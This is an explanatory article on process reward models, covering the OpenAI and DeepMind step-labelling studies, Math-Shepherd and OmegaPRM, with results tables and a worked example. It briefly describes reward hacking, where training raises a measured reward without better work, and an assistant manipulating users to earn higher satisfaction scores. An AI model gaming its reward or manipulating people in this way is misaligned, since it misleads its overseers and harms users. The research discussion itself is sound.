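# Process reward models: from step-by-step supervision to their reported abandonment

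## What a process reward model is

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a language model's solution to a problem. The older outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score. Researchers developed both mainly on mathematics problems, where a solution takes several steps, an early mistake can make the later steps wrong, and a short program can check the final answer. They use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, to guide a language model as it writes, and to train it. How much PRMs help with training has been disputed since DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a sceptical account in 2025.

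### Chains of thought, policies and rewards

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does much better on problems that need several operations if it writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school word problems when it wrote full solutions, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give just the answer. A step is one unit of the chain, usually a line or a paragraph, that a person or a model can score on its own.

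The policy is the language model that writes the solutions. The term comes from the theory of decision-making, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, apply it to mathematics by treating each step as an action, and the problem together with all the steps so far as the situation. A policy usually has some randomness, so it will produce many different solutions if given the same problem a hundred times, some right and some wrong.

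A reward is a number that measures how good an output was. In mathematics, a simple program can compute it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a program that compares the model's final answer with the known answer. The model has to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that the program can find it. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases check the result. A correct result gets 1 and anything else gets 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. This is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the final result. When there is no reference answer, or the solution to be judged is only half finished, no such rule is available, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict the judgement.

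In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a problem, the attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-reward outputs more likely and lower-reward outputs less likely. The process then repeats with the updated policy. Nobody has to supply an example solution. However, the algorithm will increase whatever the reward measures, so if a reward model overrates some kind of bad solution, training can push the policy towards producing it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises but the work doesn't improve.

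### The two scores on one solution

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the two kinds of reward model as functions. For a question q and a complete solution x, the outcome reward model returns

p = ORM(q, x),

the probability that the final answer in x is correct. If the solution consists of steps x₁, x₂, …, the process reward model returns a separate number for each step t,

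pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ),

which is the probability that step t is correct, given the question and the steps up to that point.

Suppose the policy has to solve this problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 30 of the rolls, packs the rest in bags of 6 and prices each bag at $5. How much will the bags bring in? The answer is $15, but the policy's solution goes wrong in its third line, where 18 divided by 6 should give 3. The scores below are invented, but working reward models would produce similar ones.

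| Part of the solution | ORM score | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | | 0.98 |
| Step 2: 48 − 30 = 18 rolls left | | 0.97 |
| Step 3: 18 ÷ 6 = 4 bags | | 0.04 |
| Step 4: 4 × $5 = $20 | | 0.03 |
| Whole solution, final answer $20 | 0.06 | |

Both models give the solution a low score, but only the PRM scores show where the error is, because they drop at the line that introduced it.

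Step 4 shows that "correct" needs a more exact definition than the formula gives. Its arithmetic is right, since four times five is twenty, but it relies on a wrong count of bags. Uesato and colleagues label a step correct only if all the steps so far are correct, so step 4 fails. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoid the question by giving their model no labels after the first wrong step. Other developers train on labels for a step's value, meaning its expected contribution to reaching the right final answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish these from labels for correctness, but the literature uses the name PRM for models trained on either type. The two types of label can disagree. A policy that often corrects its own mistakes may still reach $15 after a wrong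 step 3, so that step can have a moderate value even though it is incorrect.

### Where outcome models came from

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the ORM as a "verifier", and later papers such as *V-STaR* (2024) call it an ORM. They had collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did poorly on them after ordinary training on worked solutions. Extrapolating from the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems. They attributed the poor results to the inability of language models at the time to correct a solution once it had gone wrong.

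So they split the job between two networks. They first trained a generator on the worked solutions for two passes through the data, stopping there because longer training made its solutions too alike. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier on these marked solutions to output the probability that a given solution is correct. At test time the generator again wrote 100 solutions per problem, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain they equate with a thirtyfold increase in size. The verifier helped only when the training set was large enough; on small sets it overfitted to the correct answers before it learned much about correct reasoning.

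An ORM can also produce a running score, which blurs the line between the two kinds of reward model. Cobbe and colleagues had the verifier make a prediction after every token, and this version eventually beat one that scored only the finished text. In one of their examples, the score starts high and falls as the solution proceeds, until a clear arithmetic mistake shows that the solution is wrong. The model is still an ORM because every token in a solution has the same training label, right or wrong, based on the final answer. Its running score estimates the chance that a partial solution will eventually succeed, so it does the job of what researchers call a value model. A PRM in the strict sense learns from labels for the individual steps.

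Cobbe and colleagues also noted that the marking program passes solutions that reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. They found that a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, and inferred that the verifier may often rely on rather coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

### Why step scores looked attractive

Lightman and colleagues' main argument for step labels is that they help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a solution caused its success or failure. A reward model trained only on final answers is given only the fact that the baker solution failed, and has to learn from thousands of other solutions that the error was in the division and not the multiplication. This is harder on difficult problems, because when most attempts contain an error somewhere, marking one more as failed adds very little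 information.

If 95 of every 100 attempts at a hard problem fail, the label "wrong" carries only about 0.07 bits of information (−log₂ 0.95). If an attempt has ten steps, and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, a label that also identifies that step adds about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), more than forty times as much. Step labels add nothing to a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, so their advantage comes entirely from solutions that contain an error. Those solutions are the majority on hard problems, where a better model would be most useful.

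The argument is about training the reward model, but it plausibly extends to the policy. Under an outcome reward, the two correct lines of the baker solution receive the same penalty as the faulty division, whereas a step score could penalize only the division. But the policy makes many attempts, and correct lines also appear in successful solutions, where they are rewarded. Over a large enough sample, much of the misplaced penalty therefore cancels out. Whether step scores still help depends on how many attempts a developer can run and how often those scores are wrong. Lightman and colleagues did not test this because they kept their generator fixed.

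Step scores were also meant to catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Suppose another attempt at the baker problem correctly finds 18 rolls and 3 bags, then ends with "18 − 3 = 15, so the bags bring in $15". Subtracting bags from rolls makes no sense, but $15 is the right answer, so a final-answer check gives the solution full marks. A PRM can mark down the last line. An ORM may also penalize the error, even though its training labels count any solution with the right final answer as correct. Cobbe and colleagues show a hand-picked case in which their verifier gave a low score to a faulty explanation with a correct answer. Researchers also saw a safety benefit in rewarding the reasoning itself, because doing so could keep models to methods that people can follow and endorse.

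A program can easily mark a final answer, but Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate this for steps and relied on people instead.

### Three uses of a step score

The simplest use of a reward model is to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so developers have to combine the step scores into one, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest. With either method, one bad step gives the whole solution a low score.

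Step scores can also guide a search while the solution is being generated. The policy proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the system continues from the best and drops the others. If the candidates for the third line include both "18 ÷ 6 = 4" and "18 ÷ 6 = 3", a good PRM scores the correct one higher, so the system drops the error before later steps depend on it.

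The remaining use is in training, where the step scores replace or supplement the final-answer reward during reinforcement learning and permanently change the policy. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) expect this dense feedback to make credit assignment more stable and learning faster.

A PRM that does well in one of these roles may do badly in another, because different mistakes matter in each. Best-of-N only needs a sensible ranking of complete solutions, and a PRM that overrates them all equally doesn't change the ranking. In a search, giving a sound second step too low a score eliminates every solution that would have followed from it. Uesato and colleagues saw a modest effect in this direction in early trials, where selecting after each step gave a final-answer error 1 to 2% higher than selecting among complete solutions. Training is more demanding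 still, because the policy keeps moving towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including solutions unlike any in the PRM's own training data.

That last problem begins to appear even when the verifier is used only to select solutions and the policy does not learn from its scores. When Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier to choose from ever larger pools, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suspected that a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and that picking the top score readily finds them. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection and feeds the result back into the policy, so one would expect it to find such solutions sooner.

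Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the published comparisons. PRMs often beat ORMs at selection and search on multi-step problems, provided the step scores are reliable. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes do better. They add that papers most often report a reward model's accuracy at telling good solutions from bad, which may not predict how well it works for selection, search or reinforcement learning.

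In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used a PRM to choose among sampled solutions to 500 problems from the difficult MATH benchmark. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, well ahead of their ORM. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* listed PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts", while acknowledging that they are good at reranking answers and can assist a guided search. One explanation is that PRMs help with selection but their gains do not carry over to training. Another is that the gains could carry over, but DeepSeek's attempt failed because of its labels, its definition of a step or the way it used the scores.

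## Step labels from people in the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments

Much of the early evidence on PRMs comes from two experiments in which people marked model-written solutions step by step. Uesato and colleagues ran the first at DeepMind in 2022 and found that step labels made little difference to how often the final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues ran the second at OpenAI in 2023, on harder problems and with about eighty times as many labels, and found a clear advantage for step labels.

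### How DeepMind set up the comparison

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from Cobbe and colleagues, and measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of test problems the system answers incorrectly. The trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Uesato and colleagues were particularly interested in these wrong steps because a final-answer check misses them.

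The DeepMind researchers compared policies that had received different amounts of human guidance. One was trained to imitate the worked solutions that come with GSM8K (supervised fine-tuning). Another was given only five worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting) and was then trained on its own attempts that reached the right number. The second policy needed one to four tokens of human-written answer per problem, whereas a worked solution has hundreds.

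At test time, each policy wrote 96 solutions to every problem. Without a reward model, the system used majority voting to pick the most common final answer. With a reward model, it added up the scores of solutions that shared a final answer, picked the answer with the highest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The marked step and all later steps were labelled incorrect. Because the budget was small, they collected labels for three solutions to each of a set of problems where the fine-tuned policy's majority answer was wrong.

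Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators, and 21 passed by finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. For a fifth of the problems, two annotators marked the same solutions. The researchers discarded all the work of four annotators who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. This removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. On the problems with double marking, the remaining annotators agreed about the first wrong step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly too high because the researchers had used the same problems to decide whom to exclude.

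That was too little data to train a PRM from scratch, so the PRM started from the parameters of the trained ORM. The ORM had learned from 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. The experiment therefore compares an ORM with the same ORM after brief further training on step labels, which would tend to make the two look alike.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

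The table gives the main results, with a range after each trace error. For each system, two annotators marked 200 solutions that reached the correct answer. The lower figure is the share of solutions in which both annotators found an error, and the upper figure is the share in which at least one did.

| How the policy learned | How the system chose an answer | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
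|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority voting | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitating worked solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitating worked solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot, then final answers | Majority voting | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Few-shot, then final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Few-shot, then ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
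| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

For the policy that imitated worked solutions, adding either the ORM or the PRM helped far more than choosing one over the other. The ORM cut the final-answer error from 22.3% to 14.8%, and the PRM cut it to 14.1%. Trace error was 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, a difference of about two solutions in 200.

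The scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the system with the PRM declined the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered.

Training on final answers alone had a larger effect on the reasoning. The few-shot policy got nearly as many answers right as the policy that imitated worked solutions, but with ORM selection its trace error was 12.4%, about three times as high. In one example chosen for its bad reasoning, the problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly multiplies three by two, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reaches the correct answer of 12. Its training did not penalize nonsensical steps like this one when the final answer was right.

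The few-shot policy does worse on both the lower and upper figures, which gives some support to the threefold gap even though the ranges overlap. But the lower figures, 2.1% and 0.6%, represent only about four solutions and one solution. Nearly all of the gap comes from steps that only one of the two annotators considered wrong.

Annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution with a correct answer was sound. Most of these solutions were sound, however, so two people marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear-cut mistake, whereas a flaw in one with a right answer can be subtle. Human labels were therefore least reliable for the errors that an answer check misses.

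### An ORM that agreed with the step labels

The ORM in this experiment also made a prediction after every step, so Uesato and colleagues could compare its predictions with both the outcome labels and the human step labels. They expected it to match the outcome labels because it was trained only on those. It matched the outcome labels 77% of the time, but the human step labels 85% of the time.

The failed baker solution shows part of the reason. Its first two lines are correct, but both carry the outcome label "wrong" because the final answer is $20. At line 1, an ORM cannot predict that the division in line 3 will go wrong. If it gives line 1 a high score, that score conflicts with the outcome label but matches the human one.

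This explanation is incomplete, because Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at the last step. There, the two labels differ only if the answer is right and the reasoning contains a mistake. The ORM still agreed more with the human labels, so it must have been marking down some right answers with bad reasoning. It also cut the imitating policy's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with the right final number, so a model that checked only that number could not have reduced it.

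Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a network to learn to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer internally and compare. They warn against generalizing from mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer and outcome labels therefore carry a lot of information about the steps. In other fields, a bad process may produce a highly rated result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction scores. A reward model trained on such outcome labels would learn to give manipulation high scores.

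### Training on the scores

The DeepMind experiment also used reward models to train policies, which the later OpenAI study did not. It trained them by expert iteration, in which the policy generates many candidates, a selection rule picks the good ones, the policy learns to imitate those, and the cycle repeats. One version kept solutions with the right final answer, and another kept the solution with the highest ORM score. In the PRM version, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step, and the system kept the one with the highest PRM score before going on to the next step.

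When the system could choose among 96 solutions, training the imitating policy with PRM scores gave a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8%. Training it with ORM scores gave 12.7% and 3.4%, so step labels had no visible advantage. When the policy had to write a single solution, taking the most likely token each time, the ORM version had a final-answer error of 31.2%, compared with 34.4% for the PRM version and 35.0% for training on final answers alone.

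One possible reason is the step-by-step selection. In early trials of that method at test time, Uesato and colleagues sometimes found no valid next step among the 96 candidates, even though one existed, often because the candidates all made the same mistake. Whole solutions varied more. The PRM version built its training examples one step at a time, so it may have had the same lack of variety.

When the few-shot policy was trained on ORM scores instead of final answers, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers conclude that an ORM can replace much of the human feedback on steps. Disagreement between annotators weakens that conclusion. If an error counts only when both annotators mark it, trace error rises from 2.1% to 2.6%, so the whole improvement is in steps that one annotator marked wrong and the other accepted.

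### What OpenAI's labellers marked

Lightman and colleagues studied the question with GPT-4 as the base model and the MATH benchmark, whose competition problems are much harder than those in GSM8K. They used a version of GPT-4 that had been trained only to predict text, before any reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then taught one copy, the generator, to write each step on a new line.

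Labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral. Positive meant the step was correct and reasonable, and negative meant it was incorrect or unreasonable. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that was subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. Having a separate neutral rating let Lightman and colleagues decide later whether to count these steps as good or bad.

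The written instructions required a good step to be both correct and something the labeller could verify in about 30 seconds, perhaps with a calculator. If checking a step took pencil and paper, the labeller was to mark it bad because the model hadn't explained it well enough. A PRM trained on these labels will therefore give higher scores to steps that are easy to follow, and may give a low score to a correct step that skips too much.

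For example, one problem in the released data is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The first two lines of the model's solution give the goal and a possible method, factoring both numbers. The labeller rated both lines neutral because they are true but make no progress. The third line gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller rated it negative. The labeller did not rate the remaining thirteen lines, even though several factor 20! correctly, and instead rated four alternative versions of the third line, one of which repeated the mistake.

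Stopping at the first error kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because the only extra information in a step label was the location of that error. Lightman and colleagues also argue that it kept the human work similar for both kinds of label, since without an answer key, a person checking a solution has to look for its first mistake anyway. The rule suits solutions that never recover from an error better than those in which the model goes back and corrects itself.

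The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. About 4,500 of the problems come from the original MATH test set. Lightman and colleagues moved them into training to reduce overfitting and tested only on the remaining 500.

### Choosing which solutions to label

Labelling a solution with an obvious blunder does little to improve a reward model, which can probably detect the blunder already. Lightman and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current model is used to help choose what people label next. They generated many solutions to each problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and sent labellers the ones that scored highly but ended in a wrong answer. Apart from occasional grading errors, the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions. They retrained the PRM several times as labels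 came in and used each new version to choose the next batch.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that active learning made labelling 2.6 times as efficient, meaning that a reward model would need 2.6 times as many randomly chosen solutions to do equally well. The estimate comes from a simulation with smaller models, since running the human labelling twice would have cost too much. In the simulation, a small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Four fifths of the training sample were the wrong-answer solutions with the highest scores, and the rest were the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether their answers were right or wrong.

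With 200 solutions per problem, the method did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because it was using up a large part of the pool and the sample became less varied. Retraining the selecting model between rounds, as the human labeling project had done, was unstable in the simulation and brought no improvement, and Lightman and colleagues could not find out why.

### The result on MATH and its confounds

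The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The solution that the PRM ranked highest, based on the product of its step scores, was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM was ahead at every number of solutions per problem tested, and its lead grew as that number increased. Combining its scores with majority voting, which had helped slightly in DeepMind's experiments, made no noticeable difference.

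As Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM learned from 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a set that is about ten times as large as PRM800K and doesn't overlap with it. The PRM learned from solutions that active learning had selected for being deceptive. Training the ORM on those solutions would have been no fairer, since most of them end in wrong answers.

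Another confound was that the ORM's training labels counted solutions with the right answer as correct even when the reasoning was faulty. Some of the ORM's disadvantage could therefore come from these bad labels, and better outcome labels would fix that part without anyone marking steps.

Separating these effects with human labellers would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM to label solutions instead. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small generator, whose base model took roughly 200 times less computing power to train than GPT-4. They then trained three small reward models on identical sets of solutions, each with different labels: the large PRM's labels for each step, its labels for whole solutions, and the usual check of the final answer.

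The model trained on step labels chose the right answer from 500 solutions more often than the other two, at every training set size. Active learning can't explain this, since all three were trained on the same randomly sampled data. Lucky answers, where faulty reasoning reaches the right result, can't fully explain it either. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM produced a better reward model than the answer check, which suggests that lucky answers had done some harm, but that model still did worse than the one trained on step labels. The large PRM labeled the data for both models, but only the step labels marked where the error was.

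The experiment is a fairly convincing answer to both confounds, but the small models learned from the large PRM's imitation of human labels, so its errors would have passed into their training data. The test was still independent of the large PRM because it counted correct final answers.

### New exam questions

Lightman and colleagues also tried the large reward models on exams in physics, calculus and chemistry and on the AMC, an American mathematics competition. They chose recent tests so that the base model was unlikely to have seen the questions. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question.

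| Exam | Questions | PRM (%) | ORM (%) | Majority voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The PRM did best on every exam. The ORM's small overall lead over majority voting comes entirely from the AMC, whose problems most resemble those in MATH. On the three AP exams, the ORM did worse than majority voting. With 45 to 84 questions per exam, the individual figures are rough, but they suggest that what the PRM learned about good steps carried over to chemistry and physics better than what the ORM learned.

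### Why the two studies disagreed

Lightman and colleagues point to three differences from the DeepMind experiment: a stronger base model, harder problems and much more human feedback. They attribute the different results mainly to the amount of feedback. Their small-scale results suggest that a little step supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that more step supervision does better. The DeepMind comparison fits the first finding, since its ORM had trained on more than 400 times as many solutions as annotators had marked for its PRM. At OpenAI the ratio was closer to ten.

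The difficulty of the problems probably mattered too, since step labels are most informative when most attempts fail. But difficulty can't have been enough by itself, because a PRM also needs suitable labels to gain any advantage on hard problems. Uesato and colleagues showed this when they tested their models on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH without further training. The PRM gave a final-answer error of 67.7%, no better than majority voting at 67.6% and slightly worse than the ORM at 65.4%. That PRM was trained only on grade-school problems, so the result is weak evidence about what one trained on harder material could do.

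The studies also differ in scope, and later discussion of PRMs has sometimes blurred the difference. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train their generator with reinforcement learning, so their 78.2% measures only how well a PRM selects from finished solutions. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI announced the result as a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and said the method had a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Readers could easily conclude that the model writing the solutions had learned from step rewards. Only DeepMind's study tested anything like this kind of training, and its PRM scores did no better than ORM scores.

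### The price of human labels

Both teams designed their experiments around the effort of collecting labels. Uesato and colleagues used a single dataset partly because they would have had to recruit people able to judge each new one. OpenAI required its labellers to pass a 30-question screening set, then kept checking their work by including solutions with known labels in each later batch. The solution about 20! took its labeller just over four and a half minutes. That one case may not be typical, but at that pace 75,000 solutions would take nearly 6,000 hours.

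Labeling steps in harder mathematics requires more expensive annotators. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark that tests how well models check solutions to very difficult problems. Mathematical experts, most with graduate training in the subject, annotated its solutions step by step, using the official solutions for reference. Each annotation then went through three rounds of review. The project took more than 500 hours of human work and produced only a test set.

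More labels on the same problems may also be a poor use of money. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compares PRM800K, which has 800,000 labels on only 12,000 problems, with a set of 100,000 solutions to 100,000 different problems, and reports that the more varied set consistently produced better PRMs. It concludes that the variety of problems matters more than the number of step labels. The two sets were also labeled by different methods, though, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

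Uesato and colleagues had already tried a cheaper source of labels, an existing automatic rule that judges a step by matching the results of its calculations as text. They trained a step-level reward model on these labels. Selecting answers with this model gave a final-answer error of 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for the PRM trained on human labels and 14.8% for the ordinary ORM.

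## Step labels from sampled continuations

Marking steps takes people hours, whereas a program can check a final answer with very little computation. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used answer checks to label steps. It had a language model finish a partial solution several times and judged the latest step by how often the completions reached the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) independently developed the same idea at about the same time, and the method became a widely used source of training data for PRMs.

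### Labelling a step by what follows it

The method needs a problem with a known answer, a solution to label, and a completer, which is the language model that writes the continuations. To label step t, a program cuts the solution after that step and gives the completer the problem and steps 1 to t. The completer samples N continuations, or rollouts, each of which runs to a final answer. The program counts the number m that match the known answer, then moves on to the next step. Researchers call the results Monte Carlo labels, after the general term for estimating a quantity by random sampling. There are two versions:

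soft label = m / N

hard label = 1 if m ≥ 1, and 0 if m = 0

Under the hard label, a step is good if any of the completer's continuations from it reaches the right answer. Suppose the completer writes eight continuations from each of two steps in the failed solution to the baker problem, whose correct answer is $15.

| Last step before the cut | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
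|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: 48 − 30 = 18 rolls left | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes |
| Step 3: 18 ÷ 6 = 4 bags | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | No |

Step 2 is correct, and the two continuations from it that fail do so because of mistakes the completer made later. After the faulty step 3, six continuations continue with four bags, but the other two redo the division and reach $15. The soft labels rank the two steps correctly, while the hard labels are the same for both.

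The PRM then learns to predict the labels by minimizing the cross-entropy loss −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is the label and p is the predicted score. On average, this loss is lowest when p equals the mean label. If v is the completer's true chance of success from a step, the mean soft label is v and the mean hard label is 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ. With eight continuations, the mean hard label is above 0.999 when v is 0.75 and still 0.90 when v is 0.25. A PRM trained on hard labels would therefore score both baker steps highly, and a larger N would bring the scores even closer together. Soft labels become more accurate as N grows, but at N = 8 their standard error can still be as high as 0.18.

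Shao and colleagues saw this pattern when they marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate with more continuations, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. The 86% may be too high an estimate, since a completer trained without the test questions produced much worse labels. Shao and colleagues concluded that a completer should learn the questions beforehand.

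In their experiments, verifiers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Luo and colleagues later found a larger difference. A PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

### What Math-Shepherd reported

To build their training set, Shao and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several small models, removed duplicates and labelled every step using eight continuations from a 7-billion-parameter completer. This gave about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *From Static to Dynamic* that solutions in the set average six to seven steps, which implies between 21 and 25 million continuations. Shao and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard labels, which required no changes to an ordinary language model.

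They used the PRM to choose among 256 solutions and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and gave a reward at the end of each step instead of only at the end of the solution. The table shows results for the model that did best in selection and for the stronger of the two models they trained with PPO.

| Model and use | Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
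|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-67B, choosing among 256 solutions | Majority voting | 88.2 | 45.4 |
| | ORM | 92.6 | 45.3 |
| | PRM | 93.3 | 47.0 |
| | Voting weighted by ORM scores | 92.4 | 47.0 |
| | Voting weighted by PRM scores | 92.5 | 48.1 |
| Mistral-7B, writing one solution | Before reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| | PPO with ORM rewards | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| | PPO with PRM rewards at each step | 84.1 | 33.0 |

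When used for selection, the PRM beat the ORM by less than a point on GSM8K and about two points on the MATH subset, which fits the earlier finding that step labels help more on harder problems. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern using soft labels and Google's PaLM 2 models, with gains over an ORM of 0.67 points on GSM8K and 4.16 on MATH. They also gained 0.92 points on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks where test cases replace the known answer.

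The reinforcement-learning result was more novel, since DeepMind's earlier experiment had found no benefit from training on PRM scores. Mistral-7B gained 6.2 points on GSM8K with step rewards and 3.9 with ORM rewards. The 2.3-point difference is about 30 of the 1,319 test problems. Chance is a less likely explanation because MATH showed a smaller gap in the same direction and a second model gave similar results. But the ORM is a trained network that can misjudge a solution. None of the PPO runs used the answer check itself as the reward, so the experiment does not show whether step scores beat the kind of outcome reward that DeepSeek-R1 later used. Several of the Math-Shepherd researchers worked at DeepSeek, which listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts 13 months later.

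Shao and colleagues also report that a PRM trained on their labels did better on MATH than one trained on OpenAI's PRM800K. Their dataset was about four times as large and contained solutions from models similar to those they were testing, whereas PRM800K contains solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They don't claim that the automatic labels are more accurate.

### Finding the first error by binary search

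Labelling every step of a k-step solution takes N × k continuations, where N is the number sampled per step, so 16 steps with eight continuations each require 128. Luo and colleagues at Google DeepMind reduced this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It relies on the finding by Lightman and colleagues that a PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first wrong step. OmegaPRM therefore only has to find that step, which it does by binary search instead of testing every step.

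Suppose a solution has eight steps and a wrong final answer. The program cuts it after step 4 and samples continuations. If at least one reaches the right answer, the program treats the first four steps as correct and looks for the error in the second half. It then cuts after step 6. If some of those continuations also succeed, it cuts after step 7. If all of the continuations from there fail, step 7 is the first error. The search takes three rounds of sampling instead of eight. In general it needs about N × log₂ k continuations, or 32 for the 16-step solution, and doubling the length of a solution adds only one more round.

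Luo and colleagues state that this assumes a check with no false positives or false negatives. Every cut before the first error must produce at least one success, and every cut after it must produce none. The baker solution violates the second condition, because two continuations recovered from the wrong division. A binary search that cut after step 3 would continue among the later steps and place the error at step 4, whose multiplication is correct. Exhaustive labelling would also mislabel step 3, but this would not affect the labels of the other steps. In a binary search, a wrong result at the first cut permanently discards the half that contains the error.

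To reduce such mistakes, Luo and colleagues first had the model attempt each training problem 32 times and dropped the problems it always or never solved. A model can recover from almost any error on very easy problems, and it may fail on very hard ones even after a correct start.

### Reusing the continuations

OmegaPRM also saves work by keeping the continuations that the earlier methods discarded after counting. A continuation that ends in a wrong answer is itself a solution with an error to find, and its opening steps already have an estimated success rate. The algorithm stores the continuations in a tree, in which solutions that begin with the same steps share a branch, and repeatedly picks one for the next binary search. Its preference for a continuation depends on the success rate c at the point where the continuation starts and on its length in tokens:

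Q = 0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500)

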